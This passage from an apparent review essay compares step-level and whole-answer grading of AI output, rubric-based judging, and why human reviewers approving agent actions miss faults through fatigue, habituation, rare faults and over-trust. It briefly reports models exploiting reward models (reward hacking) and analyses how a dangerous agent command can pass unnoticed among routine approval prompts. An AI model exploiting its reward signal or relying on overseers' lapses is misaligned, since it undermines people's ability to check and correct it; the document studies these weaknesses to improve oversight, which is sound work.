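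The winning model is also told to verify the solution step by step, and its critiques go through the argument line by line before ending in one yes or no. The step model that writes critiques produces similar text, but it has to give a verdict on each line and stops at the first one it rejects. The two therefore differ mainly in the form of the judgment, and only partly in how closely they examine the solution. A model that gives only a final verdict can notice a doubtful line and see whether it matters before deciding. The single-verdict critique was also the slowest method, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.031 for the step-by-step critique and 0.0005 for either direct scorer.

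The mathematics data differed from the data for other fields in more than subject matter. People labelled the steps in mathematics, while a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled them in the other fields. The mathematics data may also have put the outcome models at a disadvantage. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train an outcome model on those solutions alone, because their selection method had filled the set with wrong answers. The reversal could therefore reflect weaker step labels outside mathematics, weaker outcome training within it, or a real difference between reasoning in mathematics and in fields such as law.

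### Why longer solutions cause trouble

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the reversal to length. They prove that the error of a step-based score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. If the score for a solution is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, so the step errors add up too. For a solution of T steps, the average squared error of the logarithm is at least:

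(σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the average variance of a step's error. Neighbouring errors can offset each other; k is the number of steps over which this can happen, and ρ limits how strongly. If σ² is 0.01, k is 2 and ρ is 0.001, the typical error in the estimated probability is at least a factor of 1.3 after 10 steps and 2.2 after 100. A reward model that writes critiques raises the bound further, because two critiques of the same solution can differ, which adds variance at each step.

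The matching theorem for outcome models gives a limit that doesn't depend on the solution's length, but only because it assumes that the variance of an outcome model's error stays below a fixed ceiling at any length. The 30-step example in the previous section made the same assumption about the whole-solution judge, and the theorem doesn't justify it. The proof also assumes that a correct ending implies that every step was correct, which excludes solutions that recover from an error.

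The measurements partly support the theorem. When Lee and colleagues sorted solutions by length, both process models lost more accuracy on long ones than the outcome models did. They also tested whether reward models improved less on a majority vote in those of the 14 fields where solutions were longer. For the critique-writing step model, the correlation between length and improvement was −0.61. For the direct process scorer it was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero over 14 fields. The outcome models had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40.

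The strong result for the critique-writing step model is also partly due to how it was trained. A larger model wrote the training critiques, and Lee and colleagues kept only those that agreed with the existing labels. An outcome critique has to match only one label, but a step critique has to match every label up to the first error, so long solutions tend to drop out. About 51 per cent of outcome critiques and 28 per cent of step critiques passed the filter, with the step figure falling to 13.5 per cent in engineering. The step model therefore trained mostly on short solutions and then had to grade long ones. A looser filter raised the survival rate to 45.5 per cent but improved the final results by only about half a point, so the filter explains at most a small part of the gap.

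### Labels that no person wrote

Few organisations can pay experts to grade every step in law or medicine, so most step labels outside mathematics come from models. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping some of the human ones. The direct process scorer got worse quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while the critique-writing scorer declined less. Random flips are a mild form of error, because a labelling model's mistakes tend to repeat from one solution to the next.

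*ProcessBench* gives some idea of how good the labelling model was. Zheng and colleagues tested how often models found the first faulty step and how often they passed sound solutions, then combined the two rates into a score out of 100. Llama-3.1-70B, which labelled steps for Lee and colleagues, scored 52.7. Its task in their study was easier because it could see the right answer, but 52.7 is still a weak score. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 with no special training in step grading. When Lee and colleagues used a newer model to replace 60 per cent of the step labels, the direct process scorer gained about one point. It then beat the direct outcome scorer but remained more than three points behind the single-verdict critique.

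All the reward models in that study had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Better labellers would remove some of the noise that hurt step grading, but they would not reduce the ambiguity over what a correct step is.

Another way to label steps automatically, without anyone's judgement, is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. The count measures how promising the step is rather than whether it is correct, and on hard problems the two can differ. Suppose a model finishes correctly from a sound step only 10 per cent of the time, and a step passes if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. All eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the sound step gets a bad label 43 per cent of the time. A faulty step from which the model reaches the right answer equally often gets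 a good label 57 per cent of the time.

More attempts reduce the sampling error but leave the two steps indistinguishable. The labels also depend on which model completes the solutions, according to Zheng and colleagues, so they may be wrong for another model's solutions. In their tests, three process reward models built with this approach scored between 27 and 32, and one trained on human labels scored 56.5. The underlying language models also differed, so the labels explain only part of that gap. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with a cruder method, which labelled steps by matching their intermediate numbers. On grade-school problems, choosing solutions with those labels gave 15.9 per cent wrong answers, more than the 14.8 per cent for final answers alone and the 14.1 per cent for human step labels.

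The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into the same difficulties in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model that learned to reason by trial and error, gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. Fine-grained steps are hard to define outside a few domains. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and manual ones don't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit a reward model that scores its steps, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process.

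DeepSeek grants that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used them, but objects that the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation in training. It also rejected learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks because a model can exploit them, as it can process reward models. Instead, it used fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the answer key or running code against test cases. With those rules alone, an early version of the model went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. DeepSeek's experience is evidence for using mechanical checks of results where they exist, but it is little evidence on whether a person should grade a whole answer or its parts.

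### Right answers with wrong steps

The best argument for step grading comes from *ProcessBench*. On its hardest problems, experts found a faulty step in 259 of 500 solutions that had reached the right answer, or 51.8 per cent. Grading only the final answer would pass all 259, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on answers alone has a built-in limit. The share of such solutions rises with difficulty, from 3.5 per cent on grade-school problems, so these errors are most common where people most need help with checking.

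The four sets contain 521 such solutions, about 15 per cent of the total. Lee and colleagues use them as evidence for the opposite case, treating them as successful recoveries from an early mistake. They find that process models wrongly reject these solutions far more often than outcome models do. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made the outcome models better on this group and the process models worse, possibly because a larger model more closely follows the rule that nothing after an error can be right.

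The labels cannot show who is right, because the experts stopped at the first error. Some of these solutions may later correct it, and others may reach the right answer by luck or despite a gap in the argument. Lee and colleagues judge each solution by its final answer, so a reward model that approved everything would get a perfect score on this group. To check that their outcome models were using the reasoning, they swapped in steps from other solutions and kept the ending, and the models' scores fell sharply. This shows that the models can detect some nonsense, but a subtle error in an otherwise sensible argument is much harder to detect.

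How much a faulty step matters depends on what the solution is for. An engineer who needs only a number, and can test it, loses nothing if the model made a mistake along the way but still reached the right answer. A student who copies the method learns the mistake, and a mathematician cannot use a proof with a faulty step. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

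The 51.8 per cent figure is a strong reason to read the reasoning, but a person can do that and still give a single verdict at the end. When one consistent judge supplied all the labels, Lightman and colleagues found that such a verdict beat the answer key and that step labels beat both. With noisier labels across 14 fields, Lee and colleagues found that a single verdict after a step-by-step reading worked better than step labels. The advantage of step labels therefore depends heavily on how reliably someone can give them, and Uesato and colleagues' raters were least reliable on solutions with right answers.

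## Scoring answers criterion by criterion or passage by passage

A reviewer can judge a mathematical proof by a fixed rule, that every step must hold, but there is no such rule for an essay, a summary or a letter to a customer. Graders usually score this kind of work on separate qualities, so someone has to decide which qualities to list and how much each one counts. The second premise, that the verdict on the whole follows from the verdicts on the parts, depends on those decisions as well as on the reviewer.

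A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguishes two kinds of itemized rubric. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as organisation and word choice. An atomic rubric breaks these dimensions down into items that the grader marks yes or no. The survey reports that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. Direct comparisons of itemized and overall judgments have produced more mixed results.

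### How a list of items becomes a score

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that uses the usual weighted average, which is the total weight of the items an answer meets divided by the sum of the positive weights. The software also allows negative weights for faults and raises any score below 0 to 0.

Suppose the company from the billing example asks a model to write to the customers it charged twice, and grades two drafts on six items.

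| Item | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the customer was charged twice | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the refund is automatic | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says what to do if the card has expired | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Apologises | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is under 150 words | 1 | Yes | No |
| Blames the customer | −4 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.9** |

Draft A says that the refund is automatic and the customer doesn't need to do anything. Two lines later, it tells everyone to confirm their card details by Friday, in case a card has expired, or lose the refund. Each sentence satisfies an item, but a customer can't follow both. The draft also never gives the amount of the refund, because nobody wrote an item for it. Draft B gives the amount and one clear instruction for people with expired cards, but it runs to 170 words.

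A stricter aggregation rule, such as "all must pass", makes things worse because draft A passes and draft B fails. The company could add one item for the amount and another requiring that the instructions don't contradict each other. But to check for contradictions, the grader has to read the whole email and consider how its parts fit together, which is the kind of judgment the list was meant to replace.

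The score also depends on how doubtful items are handled. If the grader can't tell whether draft B meets the item about expired cards, *Autorubric* can either leave the item out, for a score of 7/8 (0.875), or count it as unmet, for a score of 7/10 (0.7).

### Whether people's item scores match their overall ratings

In some settings, people build the overall verdict from the parts. Rao and Callison-Burch used 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had graded on 27 yes-or-no criteria. The data didn't include the weight of each criterion, so the weights were estimated from the assistants' total scores. On three of the four questions, a weighted sum of the criteria accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the totals. The second premise holds here because an exam mark is more or less defined as the sum of the points awarded.

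The match is much looser when people rate the whole answer separately. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, analysed 250 answers that language models gave to 50 instructions. Three experts had rated each answer from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each requirement. The rank correlation between the overall ratings and the share of "yes" answers was just over 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, the two methods would put about 77 per cent of pairs of answers in the same order.

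The people, the answers and the requirements were the same, so the difference comes from how people were asked to judge. One likely reason is that the share of requirements marked "yes" gives each requirement equal weight, while a person giving an overall rating may care about some far more than others. The correlation doesn't show which method is better, because there was no third measure of quality to compare them against.

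For student essays, people's overall and itemized scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.68. This is weaker evidence, because different people gave the two kinds of score and their rubrics didn't fully match. One rubric included the conventions of written English, while another told raters to ignore them. Huynh and colleagues also used a strict rule for combining scores: one essay ranked above another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one.

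They then tested whether itemizing makes a machine grader agree more closely with human graders. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, used the same rubrics as the human raters. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and people's. For the itemized columns, the model judged each criterion separately, and its scores were compared with people's scores on the same criterion. A range shows how the correlation varied across criteria.

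| Task | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, itemized | Llama, overall | Llama, itemized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: argument | 0.44 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.58 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Essays: response to a text | 0.70 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Essays: response to another text | 0.63 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Itemizing clearly helped only GPT-4o on the argumentative essays, where it raised agreement on four of the five criteria. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the overall rubric for that task was especially complicated, combining several difficult decisions into one score. Adding context and three example essays raised GPT-4o's agreement on the itemized criteria further, to between 0.47 and 0.55.

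When the models answered all the yes-or-no questions about an instruction at once, their agreement with people fell to 0.17, because far too many of their answers were "yes". The scales may explain part of the gap between the overall and itemized figures for instructions, since yes-or-no answers produce many more ties than ratings from 1 to 5.

### Answers that leave something out

Which method works better can depend on the type of fault in an answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, studied this using only models as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as fully, partly or not supported by the reference. The intended label for a correct but incomplete answer was "partly".

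Zhang compared three main ways of judging. An item-by-item judge listed the claims in the candidate answer and checked each against the reference. A holistic judge used a short rubric covering correctness and completeness, and was told not to split the answer into claims. A coverage judge listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer included each one. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models Zhang tested in all three roles.

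| Question set | What is wrong with the faulty answers | Item by item | Holistic | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | They leave out half of the reference's short answers | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% | 86.8–97.5% |
| QAMPARI | They list only half of the correct items | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% | 99.5–99.8% |
| TruthfulQA | They state something false, often a common misconception | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% | 95.5–98.5% |

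With a fourth model included, the holistic judge beat the item-by-item judge by 7 to 16 points on ASQA and 2 to 7 points on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, the item-by-item judge was ahead by up to 3 points, and the difference was statistically clear for two of the four models.

Omissions explain most of this pattern. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so a judge who checks only those claims finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised 16 per cent of the incomplete ASQA answers when it checked the answer's claims, about 47 per cent when it judged holistically, and 87 per cent when it checked the reference's claims. On a smaller sample, explicitly asking the item-by-item judge to consider completeness didn't close the gap. Checking the answer's claims one at a time works better for misconceptions because a misconception is itself one of the claims the judge examines.

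Fine-grained judgment therefore did best on ASQA when the list covered what the answer should contain. This is partly because Zhang made the test by cutting half of the answers out of the reference, which produces exactly the fault that a coverage judge checks for. Zhang also labelled 60 cases by hand and judged nine of the answers good enough even though they were incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution but left out its passage, which the reference also covered.

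With these more lenient labels, the order reversed. The item-by-item judges got 54 or 55 of the 60 cases right, the holistic judges 52 or 53, and the coverage judges 50 to 52. Differences of one or two cases, based on one person's labels, are weak evidence about which method is generally better. The results do show that a strict check for omissions raises false alarms when readers don't need the missing material.

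### Who writes the list

A coverage judge needs a list of everything a good answer should contain. In Zhang's test the reference answer supplied it, but for most open-ended tasks someone has to write the list. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared lists written by people with lists written by models. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already preferred one answer to the other. A team of nine experts wrote yes-or-no items for each pair, usually four to six, from the instruction alone.

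In a test on 100 of these pairs, two people used the lists to pick the better answer. They agreed with the recorded preference 92 per cent of the time when using the experts' lists and 61 per cent when using lists written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Gemini, acting as the judge, scored 83 per cent with the experts' lists and 54 per cent with its own. The choice of list mattered more than the choice of judge, since switching from the experts' lists to Gemini's lowered agreement by about 30 points, while switching from people to Gemini lowered it by less than 10.

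One pair of answers in the benchmark shows how a poor list of criteria can reverse a verdict. A user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3 per cent and calculated a total. Under the experts' list, an answer had to notice the missing information and ask for it. The model's list checked the arithmetic, which favoured the answer with the made-up rate. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The model's list checked for particular software libraries, and the answer that admitted the problem was rejected.

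Making the lists longer didn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating items automatically. Three produced 13 to 15 items per task on average, but still missed 46 to 60 per cent of the experts' items. Across all five methods, more than half of the generated items matched nothing on the experts' lists. Extra items did help when experts wrote them. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred answer 75 per cent of the time with two expert items and 85 per cent with eight. This is good evidence that finer detail helps, provided the items are the right ones.

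Both people in the human test always had a list, so the test doesn't compare detailed judgment with overall judgment. The benchmark also puts overall judgment at a disadvantage, because its selection favoured pairs in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Models that judged these pairs without a list were right only 39 to 57 per cent of the time. People without a list might have been less easily misled, but nobody tested that.

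Even a good list of criteria may not settle which answer is better. In one case, the experts' list required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Neither answer named one, and the model judge chose the answer that met four of the five items, in effect letting the other items outweigh a requirement. In another case, both answers met every item, so the judge had to choose on other grounds.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

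Judges can agree much more when they score answers item by item. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade 16 models, including themselves, on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer one overall score, the two that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. With yes-or-no items, that rose to 14. It reached 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the items, including those that every model passed and those on which a judge's verdict changed when it graded them again.

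The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the rankings from overall scores already had an average correlation of 0.986. The final filter also had an advantage, since the researchers used the same 16 models to choose which items to remove. No people took part in the grading, so the result shows only that the judges were consistent with one another.

Judges can also agree on a ranking while applying different standards. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade AI research systems on 931 yes-or-no items that AI researchers had written. One judge gave OpenAI's system an average of 0.62 and the other 0.77, though they ranked the three systems in the same order. The judges disagreed on about 28 per cent of the items about critical analysis and about 15 per cent of the items about listing things or going into depth. Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no items therefore didn't remove the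 need for interpretation.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested whether more agreement among AI judges brings their scores closer to people's. The judges were five recent models from three companies. Han and Kim split each rubric into smaller criteria and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, more clearly rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. They then compared the judges' scores with existing human ratings of news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue.

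On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the improvement came from clarifying the disputed ones. But the judges' correlation with expert ratings changed by only −0.007 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor their correlation with expert ratings changed enough to meet the thresholds Han and Kim had set in advance.

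The likely explanation is that a vague criterion can be clarified in more than one way. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is "relevant". One reader may take this to mean that the summary contains nothing unnecessary, and another that it covers all the main points. Rewriting the criterion to specify one reading helps the judges agree, but if the experts meant the other, the judges consistently apply the wrong standard. Han and Kim suggest using disagreements among models to find unclear criteria, then a few human ratings to decide what those criteria should mean.

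Simply presenting a rubric as a list of smaller criteria didn't help either. Agreement among the judges fell slightly on two of the three datasets, and their agreement with people didn't detectably change on any. The wording of criteria also caused problems in a preliminary check. One medical criterion was met only if the response asked the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response did ask such questions and should fail, then recorded the criterion as met.

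### Marking passages and attributes

People can also give finer feedback by marking where an answer goes wrong. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to do this for long answers to questions from ASQA. The annotators marked passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and passages with incorrect or unverifiable facts. Missing information has no passage to mark, but the annotators judged completeness on the whole answer, which avoids the problem with omissions in Zhang's experiment.

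The annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error or part of a sentence was irrelevant, so the researchers used those larger units to train their reward models. Annotators also agreed more on each type of error than on which of two answers was better overall. A reward model trained on the completeness labels correctly predicted 71 per cent of comparisons, against 57 per cent for one trained on overall preferences.

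Finer feedback took no longer to collect in this case. Marking the errors in one answer took about 6 minutes per question, as did comparing four answers. On 200 test questions, people judged the answer from the model trained on fine feedback more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and the answer from the model trained on preferences more complete in 9.5 per cent. The rest were ties. The model trained on fine feedback also made fewer factual errors and produced less irrelevant or repetitive text.

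When people compared the answers as a whole, the advantage was much smaller. They preferred the model trained on fine feedback in 30.5 per cent of cases and the other model in 24.5 per cent, with ties in 45 per cent. That is 61 wins against 49, and if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Fine feedback clearly reduced the errors it targeted, but the evidence that people liked the answers more overall is weak.

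Wu and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained a model to produce less toxic text. An automatic classifier assigned all the scores. Each sentence's score was the change it caused in the toxicity of the text so far, so the scores added up to the whole text's toxicity, apart from a constant, and the second premise was true by design. Scoring each sentence reduced the toxicity measure from 0.192 to 0.081, while scoring only the whole text reduced it to 0.130.

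Collins and colleagues found less benefit from fine feedback on generated images. Nine people rated each of about 5,000 images for how well it suited its description and intended use. One reward model learned directly from the average overall rating. Others first learned to predict up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was bright, distorted or funny, and then combined these into an overall score. The model trained on overall ratings predicted people's judgments of new images better than the attribute-based models did. Its advantage was greater on a fixed budget, because the researchers assumed that each attribute would cost as much to label as an overall rating.

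In this experiment, people gave the overall ratings but AI models supplied the attribute labels. The result could mean that the AI labels were poor, that the attributes were the wrong ones, or that the reward model combined them badly. The difference disappeared in a second test, where people compared new images chosen by the two kinds of reward model. They preferred the image chosen by the model trained on overall ratings 25.6 per cent of the time and the attribute-based model's choice 24.9 per cent of the time, and were unsure 49.5 per cent of the time.

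To separate these explanations, Collins and colleagues created an artificial definition of a good image that depended only on whether the image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. AI models supplied the labels too, so no human preferences were involved. Training on those three attributes gave a better reward model than training on the overall verdict. Adding the other attributes made little difference, and training only on the wrong ones made the model much worse.

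The choice of categories probably explains much of the contrast between the image and text experiments. Wu and colleagues' annotators marked definite faults that most readers would want to avoid, such as false statements, whereas being bright or funny may make an image better, worse or neither, depending on what it is for. The text annotators also marked where each fault was, while an attribute score applied to the whole image. Because people marked the text themselves, no AI model had to guess what they would have noticed.

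The time needed for finer feedback also varies with the attribute. When Collins and colleagues timed people comparing images, an overall comparison took 53 seconds on average. Judging distortion took 56 seconds, while the other seven image attributes took 13 to 24 seconds each. All eight together took about 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as an overall comparison. Much of the extra time produced no usable judgment, since people were unsure which image was more captivating in 62.5 per cent of cases and which was funnier in 98.6 per cent.

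## Why reviewers miss more as requests multiply

The fourth premise is that reviewers' attention doesn't fall as they make more judgments. If it does fall, splitting the work more finely makes each judgment worse and adds chances for error.

At least five things can make a reviewer miss a fault in a long run of requests, and they need different remedies. Anthropic's term "approval fatigue" suggests only tiredness. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help if the request leaves out facts needed to judge it.

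| Cause | Why the reviewer misses the fault | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Long work wears down attention | Misses rise with time since the last break, even on unfamiliar requests, and fall after a rest |
| Habituation | A familiar message draws less attention | Misses rise for the repeated message but not for a new-looking one shown in the same minutes |
| Rarity | The reviewer comes to expect that nothing is wrong | Misses rise when faults make up a smaller share of the requests, with the same number of requests and hours |
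| Over-trust | The reviewer relies on the machine's record or advice | The same person catches the fault when the machine's advice is hidden |
| Uninformative requests | The request lacks the facts that separate sound from faulty | A rested reviewer misses the fault on the very first request, and catches it once given those facts |

In practice the causes overlap. Someone answering the 200th prompt of the day may be tired, has read the same wording many times and has probably found nothing wrong so far. A falling catch rate alone can't show which of these is responsible.

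### Tiredness over a long session

The idea that people miss more as they tire dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In laboratory studies, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and look for an occasional double jump. They also got worse after half an hour.

The largest study of experts at work found no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. Two experts from a pool of 360 independently examined each woman's images, choosing their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers they found did not measurably change over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break. The share of women they recalled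 for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In one arm of the trial, the two experts read the same batch in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of a batch can't explain the fall in recalls.

Other evidence is less reassuring. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, radiologists detected about 5 per cent fewer cancers over their first 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19 per cent. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7 per cent in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose, the opposite of what happened in the English clinics. A reviewer's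 errors can rise or fall during a session, and time on task alone is a poor guide to how many faults get through.

The English result may not apply to approval prompts. The experts chose their own work sessions, whereas a person supervising an agent often has to interrupt other work to answer when the agent stops.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they have seen before. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at screenshots for three seconds each. Twenty security warnings and 20 ordinary program windows appeared six times each in random order. Another 20 windows appeared once each, scattered through the session, to control for tiredness.

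Activity fell steadily with repetition in 13 brain regions, including areas that process vision, and rose steadily in two that researchers associate with inattention. In most regions, the response to warnings faded about as fast as the response to ordinary windows. The participants only had to indicate whether each image was common in their experience, so the scans are evidence that the response faded, but not that people missed threats.

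In a three-week field experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), users heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't give users any rest, so this difference points to habituation rather than fatigue.

Some loss of attention to a repeated message is sensible, because familiar text takes less time to reread. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Paying less attention becomes dangerous when the wording stays the same but the action being approved changes. In the billing repair, one of 30 identically worded prompts could be for the command that rewrites customer records.

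### Faults become rarer as the units get smaller

Suppose one billing repair in ten contains a single dangerous command, and each repair takes 30 actions. If a reviewer judges whole repairs, 10 per cent of the items contain a fault, but if the reviewer judges every action separately, only one item in 300 does, or about 0.3 per cent. Finer review therefore makes faults rarer among the items the reviewer judges, even though the agent is no safer.

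People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that miss rates in visual search can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent solely because targets are scarcer. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where targets appeared on 40 to 60 per cent of trials and one where they appeared on 1 to 30 per cent.

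The analysis separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. With rare targets, the criterion became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A stricter criterion for flagging actions can by itself make reviewers miss many more faults. Suppose the evidence for sound and faulty actions forms two bell curves whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, a reviewer misses 11 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 11 per cent of sound actions. Moving the threshold 0.85 standard deviations towards the faulty side raises misses to 34 per cent and cuts false alarms to 2 per cent. If one action in 300 is faulty, the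 stricter reviewer makes about 6 errors per 300 actions instead of 32, but misses more than three times as many faults. Someone trying to be right as often as possible would therefore choose the stricter threshold, even though it is the wrong choice if a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm.

The true effect may be smaller than the average Caruso and colleagues report. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, and people who approve an agent's actions seldom get such feedback.

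People may also miss rare targets partly because they get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether their minds had been on the task. Once the researchers accounted for these reports, the target's frequency added little to their predictions of who would miss it. They still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well. The study also relied on self-reports and did not control when people's minds wandered, so it can't settle whether the wandering or the misses came first.

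The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

### Over-trust in a machine that is usually right

If one action in 300 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.7 per cent of the time but misses every dangerous action. Over-trust means accepting a machine's work because of its record or its recommendation, with less checking than the risk calls for. It often occurs when faults are rare. Rarity itself leads reviewers to want stronger evidence of a fault, whereas reviewers who over-trust may not look for evidence at all.

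Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, designed a task that can separate the two. People had 5 or 10 seconds to search each simulated X-ray of a bag, and in half the trials they had an automated aid that was 85 per cent reliable. They used a mouse to uncover parts of the image, so the researchers could track how much they inspected before deciding. If people over-trusted the aid, they would inspect less when they had it, and they would miss the items it did not detect more often than they missed items without help.

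Evidence about AI agents is thinner. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. It also cites Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings show that developers rely on the agent, but not how many faults they miss as a result.

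Mitchell and colleagues add a longer-term concern, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails.

### Requests that give people too little to go on

A small unit can be hard to judge because it is shown without its context. A prompt might show a command that updates 4,000 database records without showing which records or why. Showing more text doesn't necessarily help. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's plans, reasoning and tool calls are too dense and appear too quickly for people to follow, and that people may be unable to find out even something as simple as why the agent chose a tool.

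Hospitals have a related problem with alerts that are seldom useful. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a vaccination that was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent drop in the likelihood that the clinician accepted any given reminder. Each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10 per cent drop.

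If the first of these relationships is causal, extra reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Going from two reminders per visit to three would slightly increase the number accepted, since 3 × 0.7 is 2.1, up from 2. Going from three to four would lower it, since 4 × 0.7 is 2.8, down from 3. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit.

The researchers also tried to separate the causes. Clinicians with more patients or visits per year were no less likely to accept alerts, which is evidence against overwork as an explanation, although annual totals are a poor measure of how tired someone is at the end of an afternoon. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over the following months, which is evidence against habituation. But the study used monthly averages, which would miss a drop that ended within the first few exposures. Ancker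 and colleagues cite a trial in which the response rate for one kind of alert fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

The clinicians may have been right to ignore these alerts. Nobody checked, and a reminder that they had already rejected for a good reason deserved rejection again. When one hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, the share of alerts its pharmacists overrode fell from 93 to 86 per cent, but removing alerts that people always override would lower that share even if nobody read the others more carefully.

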